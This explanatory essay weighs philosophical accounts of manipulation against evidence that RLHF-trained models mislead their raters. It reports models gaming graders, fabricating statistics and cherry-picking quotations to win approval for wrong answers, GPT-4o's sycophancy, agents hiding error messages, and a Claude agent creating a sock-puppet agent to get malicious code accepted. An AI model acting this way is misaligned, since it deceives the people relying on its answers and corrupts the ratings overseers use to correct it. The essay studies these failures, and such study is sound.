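# Philosophical accounts of manipulation and AI models that mislead their raters

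## What does it mean for a model to influence its raters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. Raters mark the answers they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Developers turned to the method because many qualities they want in an answer are hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy for a person to recognise. However, raters can mistake an answer that only looks right for a correct one and mark it just as highly, so training can favour answers that mislead them.

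Whether this amounts to manipulation depends partly on what happens in training and partly on what the word means. In ordinary use, manipulation means getting people to think or do something without using either honest argument or force. Philosophers disagree about what else it involves.

The question has become more pressing as models have become more capable. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent RLHF there, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report for Forbes Australia, ties the warning to how models learn. Training rewards a high score rather than real help, and, in Field's paraphrase, AI systems are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a similar remark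 from another of the lectures, that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. According to the summary of an interview by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, though he gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Even someone who doubts the takeover forecast may want to know whether models are learning to influence the people who grade them.

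### From ratings to a trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the standard three-step training recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers first take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on example questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text.

Next they collect ratings and build a reward model. A rater typically sees one prompt with two answers and says which is better, often on a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually boil this down to a plain choice between A and B. They then train a second language model to give any answer a single score, such that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater would pick:

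probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and the wider the gap, the more confident the prediction.

In the last step, the model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score is only a proxy for what they want.

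No rater takes part in that last step. The model trains against a stand-in, so it learns about people's tastes and blind spots only from earlier raters' choices. But developers often repeat the process, collecting new ratings of the updated model's answers. Meta collected ratings for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. A model can therefore influence its raters and benefit from it, in the sense that an answer shaped by old ratings can sway a new rater, whose choice then shapes the next model.

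A rater also picks only the better of the answers offered. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often incorrect. Sometimes all of the answers are wrong.

### Correctness, approval and training reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to run together:

- **Correctness** is what developers want when a question has a right answer. The gold label, meaning the best available verdict, comes from experts without a time limit or from a full suite of software tests, and it costs too much to use at scale.
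- **Approval** is a rater's judgment that an answer is correct or good, and it usually comes from one person with limited time.
- **Training reward** is the score the model is optimised for, which in RLHF normally comes from the reward model.

Training reward can diverge from raters' approval because the reward model is trained on a limited number of choices and has to generalise to the rest. Lambert describes a 2022 test in which researchers at Anthropic split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against only one of them. Both scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used in training stopped carrying over to the other. The language model had begun to fit quirks of one reward model that had little to do with what raters in general preferred. Failures of this kind can be easy to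 spot. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarisation system, trained on an automatic score, whose summaries scored well but were so hard to read that a person would reject them.

The gap between approval and correctness is more worrying, because the rater's own judgment fails. Raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and are too lenient with answers that are assertive, long or flattering. The flattery can be extreme. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o responded to a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" by calling it "incredibly powerful". Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such replies when raters give too much weight to support or confidence and too little to accuracy. If rhetoric sways raters, a reward model trained on their ratings will tend to score rhetoric highly. A language model that learns to produce that rhetoric will mislead people too,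 even though it trained only against the reward model.

Researchers use "reward hacking" for both kinds of failure. The term covers any way of scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It is much broader than manipulation, because only some reward hacking involves misleading a person.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, a short identity shows how approval can rise while correctness stands still:

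approval = accuracy × approval rate of right answers + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Suppose a model gets half its questions right and raters approve 70% of the right answers. With a false positive rate of 41%, approval is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 41% = 55.5%. If the false positive rate rises to 65%, approval becomes 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 65% = 67.5%. Approval has risen twelve points, though the model answers no more questions correctly. The 41% and 65% are close to what Wen and colleagues measured before and after one of their training runs; the other figures are illustrative.

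To gain the same twelve points of approval by giving more correct answers, with the false positive rate still at 41%, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 91%. Improving accuracy also earns less approval once wrong answers are this convincing. Ten more points of accuracy would have added 2.9 points of approval at the old false positive rate, but would add only half a point at the new one. Approval also gives the developer much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. With half of all answers correct, an approved answer used to have a 63% chance of being correct and now has a 52% chance.

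The identity holds only if every rate in it comes from the same set of answers. Wen and colleagues compute their false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison fairer, but putting those rates into the identity will not give their approval totals. A higher false positive rate also does not show why raters approved the wrong answers. The raters may have become careless, or the remaining errors may be harder to detect.

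The arithmetic does establish an incentive as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) define it: a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. Convincing wrong answers do this wherever training reward tracks approval. Their paper, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also notes that a system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it trained too little to find the rewarded behaviour. Experiments are needed to show whether models act on this one.

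### Who the raters are

A rater here is any person whose judgment of a model's output helps train or evaluate the model.

Paid raters work through batches of answers under written instructions, and each judgment costs the developer a dollar or more. They usually have no personal stake in the answer. Users who click a thumbs-up or pick between two replies in a chat window often have one, because they asked the question, may hope for a particular answer, and may act on what they get. Developers sometimes train on this user feedback and sometimes only use it to compare models. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies, since people may prefer to hear that they are right.

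Wen and colleagues hired study participants to judge answers from models that had already been trained, and did not use their verdicts for further training. These participants could be misled, but the model got no reward for misleading them. That matters if a manipulator must stand to benefit, as some philosophers think. The participants' mistakes are still evidence of what would happen to raters whose verdicts do train a model.

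AI judges are language models that compare answers in place of people, for less than a cent per judgment. They have biases, including a preference for their own answers, and other models can game them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

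The grader in that study was an automated process, though, so it seems a stretch to say that anyone was manipulated. Philosophical accounts of manipulation concern targets who weigh reasons, may or may not notice influences, and have a will that someone else can bend. It is at best unclear whether an AI judge is such a target. The idea of exploiting a weakness applies most easily to an AI judge, but "reward hacking" already describes that without taking a position on machine minds. So paid raters, users and study participants can all be manipulated, but an AI judge is better described as gamed. Still, a judge that imitates human preferences may share human blind spots, so a trick that works on the judge may also work on people.

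### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of good reasons to give her. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or get her to doubt her own judgment. In this example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), each tactic could reasonably count as manipulation. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), treats manipulation as one form of power, meaning a way of getting people to do what they would not otherwise have done, alongside persuasion, coercion and physical force. So showing that an answer changed a rater's verdict is not enough to show manipulation.

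Rational persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons, but it can still lead them to a false conclusion. A model might quote a passage accurately and draw a plausible but wrong inference from it, and a rater who agrees has made an honest mistake. A model can also use flattery to win approval for a correct answer. Whether an answer is manipulative is therefore a separate question from whether it is correct.

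Coercion changes a person's options, typically through a threat. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz says that manipulation leaves the options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". An ordinary answer to a question contains no threat. Time limits and pay schemes do put pressure on raters, but that pressure comes from whoever runs the data collection.

Deception is the concept closest to manipulation. A convincing wrong answer, one that the rater approves but that is wrong according to the gold label, leaves the rater with a false belief, which is what a deceiver aims at. But plenty of manipulation involves no false belief. A child who nags for ice cream, for example, hides nothing. Some philosophers treat deception as one kind of manipulation, which they define as an attempt to induce a faulty belief, desire or emotion (the trickery account). People also usually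 say "deceive" only of someone who means to mislead, and it is unclear whether a model that has merely been optimised for approval means to do so.

Manipulation is much clearer in a case that Field reports from Christiano's account. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude was trying to get a human software maintainer to accept malicious code. It created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and helped convince the maintainer that the request was reasonable. The agent took several steps that looked deliberate to get past the maintainer, who was an obstacle rather than a rater. A wrong answer with a persuasive argument shows no such obvious signs of manipulation.

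### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when is manipulation immoral, and why?). The two are easy to confuse because "manipulative" already sounds like an accusation. A surgeon might tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% fatality rate, to steer the patient towards the choice the surgeon thinks best. Someone might call this manipulative and also think it justified. Others treat disapproval as part of the concept, so that an influence nobody could object to would not count as manipulation. If manipulation is every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then dressing up for a job interview is wrong.

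For raters, the first question is identification, which asks whether a model's influence counts as manipulation. Harm to a user who relies on a bad answer, or to a developer who trusts a corrupted rating, bears mainly on evaluation, which asks whether the influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems whatever one concludes about a system's intent, so answering no to the first question would not excuse anyone.

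Three accounts of manipulation are the main candidates here. On the bypassing account, manipulation influences people without engaging their reason, or by impairing it. On the covertness account, it is influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. On the exploitation account, it uses a bias or other weakness of the target to influence them.

These accounts can overlap. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who gave the covertness account its best-known form, also write about exploiting the target's decision-making vulnerabilities. But the same answer can count as manipulation on one account and not on another. Suppose a rater reads all of a fluent, false argument, thinks it over, knows the model is arguing for its answer, and approves it because it sounds confident. The rater used reason and could see the attempt to persuade, but a weakness for a confident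 tone led to the mistaken approval.

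## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They trained models against three stand-ins for human approval, then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training. The trained models won more approval but were no more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people more often. Other researchers have since found serious flaws in how the team trained its models, which change what the result means without invalidating it.

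### The tasks and the training rewards

One task was reading comprehension, using multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options, the right answer and the wrong answer that had tempted the most people. Three to five people working without a time limit had settled which answer was right. The model had to pick an answer and write an argument for it.

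In the other task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic coding problems from a set called APPS. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

The team started with two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained each to imitate good examples, then optimised it with reinforcement learning against a training reward.

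For the reading task, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on data from an earlier study of AI debate, in which people judged answers and arguments with no time limit. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see replies from two models, and say which is better.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how people check programs. People mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in its suite. This crude reward tracked human judgment fairly well. Its correlation with the verdicts of the study's raters was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another. The gold label's correlation with the raters' verdicts was only 0.49, so the reward matched their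 judgments more closely than actual correctness did.

The study's raters did not supply any of these rewards, so any effect on them carried over from training on a proxy. The proxy was closer to the raters' own judgments in programming, where the team built the reward around people's checking habits, than in reading, where the reward came from other people doing somewhat different jobs.

### What happened to the raters

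Thirty-five people from the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The team had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The raters who remained were probably more careful than typical raters.

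Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. At 5,000 tokens, it was too long to read in that time, so they had to search for the relevant part. Programmers had ten minutes, and could write and run their own tests. Raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and no one saw the same question twice.

Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. Programmers also had to state their confidence, and their pay ranged from $1 for a wrong verdict given with certainty to $9 for a correct one given with certainty. This encouraged programmers to overstate their confidence. A programmer who was guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting to being unsure. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence figures as real probabilities. But both groups had a financial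 reason to judge correctly. Ordinary paid raters often lack one, because a developer usually has no gold label on which to base their pay.

An answer counted as approved if the rater's confidence in it was above 50%. The results were as follows.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
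| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape model behaviour, reports that it fell by 1.8 points under the general reward model.

The study's best-known figures are increases in the false positive rate of "24.1%" on reading and "18.3%" on programming. These are percentage points; in relative terms, raters approved wrong answers about 60% more often than before in both settings. The rates are based on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, and the team's sampling method suggests there were about 100 of these per comparison. If each question got one judgment, chance alone could shift the differences by some 13 points either way,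 so the effect is clear but its exact size is uncertain.

In the table, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after the AI model was trained with the task-specific reward model, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The averages also indicate that practically all of the extra approval went to wrong answers, both in programming and in reading with the general reward model. Every error is either a wrong answer approved or a right answer not approved. If accuracy stays the same, the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved must therefore grow by half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in error. That share grew by about 14 points for programming and, allowing for the small fall in accuracy, about 9 points for reading with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model it grew by about 11 points, well above the 6-point gain in approval, so raters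 must also have approved fewer of the right answers, and training had made it harder for them both to reject wrong answers and to recognize right ones.

### Carelessness, bad luck or the reward?

Wen and colleagues checked whether the false positive rate was higher because raters had stopped trying. Readers used their full three minutes for both models. Programmers still did worse on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety among them.

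Error rates rose for most raters, so a few gullible people did not drive the averages. In the reading tasks, they rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. In programming, they rose for 90%. The probability of an average rise this large occurring by chance was about 3 in 1,000 for each reading setting. For programming, which had only ten raters, it was about 5 in 100, which is borderline.

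Any further training might also make a model more convincing, whatever it rewards. To test this, the team trained comparison models on the gold label itself, rewarding only correct answers, and had people judge a random 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the proxy rewards. In programming, raters also became better at knowing when they were right. In reading, they often chose "unsure", because the model had not been rewarded for explaining its answers well.

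This comparison is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, but it does not show whether the reward model learned from human judgments to favor clear explanations, which developers want, or explanations that merely sound good. A model trained only on correct answers learns neither preference, so its dull arguments would fool fewer people even if the other models' arguments were no worse than ordinary good writing. The raters' comments suggest a more serious problem, since some of the arguments that persuaded them relied on invented evidence.

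### What the reading models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that they had meant to build on this work. They re-ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and at first got the expected result, with the training reward rising and accuracy falling a little. Then they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. The starting model supplied with the code already chose "B" 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

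During training, the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, leaving less than a tenth of the average story, and Chandna and colleagues suspect this is the cause. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still held enough information to settle the question, and it answered no for about 86 to 88% of questions. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge of this, but it answered more than nine in ten of the questions correctly when it had the whole passage. When a passage lacks the necessary information, a model can do little except guess and then argue for its guess.

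The reward model was at a greater disadvantage because it received none of the story. It was given only the question, the two options and the argument from the model being trained, so it had to score the argument on how it read. A table in the original paper lists these inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could hardly have spotted the problem there.

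This combination is especially bad because, as the identity in the previous section implies, extra accuracy adds little approval when judges approve right and wrong answers almost equally often. A judge without the story has almost nothing to tell them apart by, except whatever makes true answers sound more plausible in general. Getting more answers right would therefore have added almost no approval, and the model had no way to do so for most questions, so it could only learn to argue better.

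Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required switching to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that can take in much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, instead of justifying its answer afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time reward and accuracy rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had ended near 50%. The training curves in their appendix run from 36% to 70%, so the starting accuracy is less certain than the improvement.

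The critics also ran the new model and new instructions with the text cut as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This makes the original result look fragile, since it depended on details of the model or the prompts. It also undercuts the critics' own summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text, because the hacking, as they define it, was absent from this run even though the text was still missing. They did not test whether the newer model or the new instructions made the difference. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a tight academic budget.

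Chandna and colleagues defined hacking as accuracy falling as reward rose, but Wen and colleagues' main finding was that human raters approved more of the wrong answers while accuracy stayed flat. A model whose accuracy is stuck near chance could still be getting more persuasive, and only a study with human raters would show it. The same is true of the fully repaired model, which still got 28% of questions wrong. No one has measured how convincing those wrong answers were. Chandna and colleagues did not redo the human study in any form or retrain with the task-specific reward model, although they see no reason why that reward model would escape the same problems.

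On programming, Chandna and colleagues only looked for similar flaws, and found milder ones. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have pushed the model towards dense code, which would be an innocent explanation for Wen and colleagues' observation that the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. The limit does not obviously explain why those programs passed the raters' own tests, but the reward for passing two easy tests is enough to explain that. In the version of their critique posted on the online forum LessWrong (2025), Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if the cuts accounted for most of the programming effect.

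### Bug or design?

Wen and colleagues replied in the same forum post that the reward models' weaknesses were deliberate. They wanted to imitate flawed human supervision and see what it would lead to, and they never prompted, trained or rewarded a model to deceive people. In their view, withholding the passage from the reward model mimics a rater who has no time to check a long source. Popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and although the leading labs have the resources to train on long texts, many other companies may not. They accept that what counts as "unintended" is debatable.

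I would not want to settle what the team intended, and for present purposes it does not matter much. -

The study's relevance depends on whether its setup resembles the way developers train models, and the reply concedes a good deal on this point. The original paper said the effect emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". *The Policy Cliff* accepted that description and called the study a "powerful, real-world demonstration". Given the reply, the study is better described as showing what happens when researchers deliberately weaken supervision.

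The comparison with a hurried rater is also a bit generous, because the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The study's own raters had three minutes, but they had the passage and could at least look for a quotation. The people in the earlier debate study did not have the whole story, but they had other help, such as a tool that marked whether a quotation was genuine. The reward model had neither the passage nor that kind of help.

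The transfer to people is more interesting because the judge did not have the story, though. Many of the arguments that the model had learned to write for that judge still convinced people who had three minutes with the story.

### Systems that learn from their users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the evidence about paid raters. They point out that misleading behaviour has already appeared in a deployed system that learned from its users.

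The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which produced the flattering replies to a self-declared prophet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

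OpenAI's pre-launch checks mostly missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

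The OpenAI case fills a gap in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the raters had no part in the training reward and the effect had to carry over to them from a proxy. At OpenAI, users' reactions went into the reward, and other users' reactions then helped persuade the company to release the resulting model. This happened in a product that, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using each week.

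The episode is much weaker as a measurement, however. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. There were no gold labels for correctness, so nobody knows whether users approved more wrong answers than before. A sycophantic reply may contain no factual errors, and a user who enjoys praise may not have come to believe anything false. The episode does show that OpenAI added a signal of user approval, got a model that users liked in testing, and decided within days that it was worse.

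In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. If real systems did the same, a developer looking at average behaviour could easily miss it. But the designers decide how gullible simulated users are, so the experiment is better evidence that training can produce manipulation than of how often real users would fall for it.

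Newer work has the same limitation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that small models rewarded only for shifting another AI model's beliefs became far more persuasive, partly by making things up. In one set of test games against a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also gave the stubborn listener more false information than they gave a neutral one. This fits the explanation of the reading task, since rewarding only persuasion does nothing to keep a model truthful. But the listeners were machines, and no ordinary developer would choose persuasion itself as the reward.

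*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) is a newer study with people, but it examines choice blindness, the tendency not to notice when someone swaps the option you chose for the one you rejected. This bears on how far developers can trust ratings, not on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. No one seems to have repeated Wen and colleagues' human study with a repaired training setup.

### How much of the finding survives

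The measurements of people still hold, since Chandna and colleagues did not challenge them and the raters were screened, paid for correct verdicts and trying at least as hard as before. Optimising a model against a proxy for approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to people who played no part in the training.

The evidence that ordinary RLHF does this, and to this degree, is much weaker. On the reading task, the effect appeared when the reward model could not check an answer and the model usually could not find the right one. A similar model that was given the story could earn reward by finding the right answer, and did. The increases of about 24 points are therefore not a good estimate of what happens in a well-run training pipeline. The programming result is stronger evidence, because its flaws are milder and a reward based on a few easy tests is a fair imitation of how the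 raters worked. But it is based on ten students and a small model, and nobody has repeated it.

Fixing the code does not necessarily fix the problem. The story was missing by accident, but raters also lack what they need when a task is too long or difficult for them to check. A developer who asks people to judge a proof or a large program in ten minutes may recreate part of the faulty setup without any bug. Even then, if the model can learn to get the answer right, and the raters notice often enough, honesty may still be the easier way to win approval. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these experiments, which helps them find right answers and probably also helps them defend wrong ones. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

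Training on paid raters' approval has been shown to make wrong answers more convincing under poor training conditions, but there is no good estimate of the effect under better ones. The case that training on users' reactions pulls models towards pleasing users rather than serving them is stronger, because this has happened in a major product, GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's users mostly approved of agreement and praise, and no one has measured whether they also came to accept more wrong answers.

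## Which cases must an account of manipulation sort?

Raters approved more wrong answers after the model's training, but the error rates do not show why. Wen and colleagues compared the answers with the reasons raters gave for their verdicts. They found that the model gained approval in several quite different ways, and a definition of manipulation that fits one of them may fit another badly.

Eleven cases are enough to distinguish the main accounts. In the first seven, a model gets approval it has not earned. The other four are controls that resemble the first seven but lack something that might matter, such as a wrong answer or a human target.

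### Seven routes to unearned approval

1. Fabricated statistics. One reading question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model chose the wrong option, that publishers would end up with more money, and backed it with invented research findings set out as quotations. In one of them, open access would raise Australia's GDP by "$25.8 million/year, or 0.03 percent". Those two figures imply an economy of about $86 billion, less than a tenth of Australia's real size, and neither has anything to do with publishers' income. The rater wrote: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

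2. A genuine but cherry-picked quotation. In one story, beings called Belphins govern the Earth, and the question was whether they are robots or aliens. They are robots. The trained model argued for aliens and quoted fragments of the story that seemed to fit, and the rater thought it had provided the evidence needed. Checking a quotation like this does not help much, because a rater who searches the story for the words will find them.

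3. A consistent argument with a subtle causal fallacy. Another question asked how hybrid journals, which mix free and paywalled articles, differ from fully open ones. The trained model reasoned roughly as follows: hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article open, so they follow "green" practices, while fully open journals only let authors pay to publish openly, so they follow "gold" ones. Two nearly identical premises cannot support opposite labels. But each step reads smoothly, and the rater saw "reasonable logic".

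4. A wrong program that passes every test the rater writes. In one example, the trained model's program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was 100% confident that it was correct. It passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The model had never seen the rater's tests, though its training had rewarded it for passing two easy ones.

5. A program too tangled to read. For another problem, the starting model put its main check in a separate function, where raters could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops and conditions with no separate functions, so raters fell back on writing tests, and the program passed them all. On the full suite it did much worse than the readable program, passing 26.8% of the tests against 58.3%. These figures describe one pair of programs and are not averages.

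6. Agreement with the rater's stated opinion. A user mentions that they think the answer is B. The model, which would have told anyone else that it is A, argues for B, and the user approves. Wen and colleagues did not test this, since their raters never told the model what they thought. But they cite earlier research on sycophancy as one reason to expect people to approve flawed answers.

7. An agent that hides error messages. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, imagine an AI agent installing graphics-card software for a user. The installation fails, but the agent has redirected the error messages to a place where the operating system discards them. A rater who compares the resulting log with one that shows the error prefers the clean one, and training then rewards the agent for hiding errors. They made up this example and kept it deliberately simple. In practice,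 they expect the problem to arise in larger systems whose logs run to thousands of lines.

### Four controls

8. A correct answer with the same polish. The answer is right and its evidence is genuine, but the tone is as assured and the layout as tidy as in the misleading answers. The trained model got about half of the reading questions right, so it had plenty of opportunity to write answers like this. A right answer supported by invented figures would be a different matter, and belongs with the fabricated statistics.

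9. An honest mistake argued in good order. A model reads the passage, quotes it fairly, draws the conclusion that the evidence seems to favour, and is wrong. "Honest" need not refer to a state of mind here. It can mean that the argument follows the evidence the model had, whatever raters tend to approve.

10. The untrained model's clumsy fabrication. "Untrained" means only that the model has not yet been through reinforcement learning. It invents evidence for a wrong answer, and the rater sees through it. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the rater found some of the evidence to be nonsense and thought that some of it supported the other answer.

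11. Gibberish that scores high with a reward model. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a model to find meaningless text that a leading reward model would score highly. In their strongest attack, all 800 responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response was a jumble of languages and programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule", and it scored 43.75 against 30.63 for GPT-5's story. Random gibberish scored below zero on average, so the text had to suit the reward model's particular quirks. No person would take it for a story.

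### What training changed

The starting model, which had learned to imitate 531 human answers with supporting arguments, already invented evidence when arguing for its answers. The fabricated statistics therefore don't show that reinforcement learning taught the model to make things up. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the trained model invented evidence because it usually could not see enough of the story to answer and could hide this by faking quotations.

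Both models invented evidence, but raters found the trained model's evidence more convincing. The starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer. Training therefore changed which fabrications raters accepted. It may also have changed how often the model fabricated, but Wen and colleagues give no count. Raters still approved more than 40% of the starting model's wrong answers on the reading task, so only some of its answers were clumsy fabrications that fooled nobody.

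Other changes are harder to judge because they look like improvements. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed raters that something was wrong. The trained model defended the same answer throughout. In programming, raters often looked first for code likely to fail on unusual inputs, for instance by reaching past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote less of it. Any developer would want consistency and careful handling of unusual inputs. But raters had been using their absence as a warning sign, and once the model stopped making the obvious mistakes, only the subtle ones were left. An account of manipulation has to deal with influence that works partly by removing genuine signs of incompetence.

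The tangled programs are different because nobody wants them. Wen and colleagues measured the readability of the incorrect programs and found that the trained model's had fewer separate functions and more branching paths. But the cap on program length may have caused this, so the model need not have learned that confusing raters earns reward.

A program's quality had little to do with how convincing it was. Wen and colleagues give full test results for four pairs of wrong programs. The trained model's program scored higher than the starting model's in two pairs (26.8% against 0%, and 44.7% against 34.2%) and lower in the other two (26.8% against 58.3%, and 32.6% against 58.1%), but it passed all of the rater's own tests in all four. Wen and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations and did not report how many of the raters' mistakes each route explains, so the pairs don't establish how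 common each route is.

### Five tests for an account

An account of manipulation should first be tested on whether it classifies cases defensibly. It should not count a correct and well-supported answer as manipulative just because it is well written, and it should provide grounds for objecting to invented statistics.

An account should also explain its verdicts, which a mere list of bad-looking behaviors, such as faking, hiding and flattering, does not do. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that definitions of this kind do not identify what the varied forms of manipulation have in common. They also offer no guidance when a model produces a tactic that isn't on the list.

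Third, we should be able to apply the account without first settling whether models have intentions. Most people who write about AI assume that models lack them, though Klenk notes that recent systems have reopened the debate. The developers in Wen and colleagues' experiment did not ask for deception, so looking for a person who intended it does not help. Klenk expects such situations to become more common as people stop writing persuasive messages themselves. An account that requires an intention to mislead could still be correct, but if its verdict on most of the first seven cases depends on what the model meant, it is not much use to someone who has to decide what to do about them.

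A fourth test is whether anyone can measure what the account describes. Klenk observes that the wording of a message often does not reveal whether it is manipulative, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Raters face the same problem with the subtle fallacy and the honest mistake. Both are orderly arguments for a wrong answer, and in principle they could be identical word for word. Any difference would then lie in how the model came to produce them, so a filter applied only to the finished answer could not separate them. A developer would need another method, such as comparing answers to the same question from before and after training.

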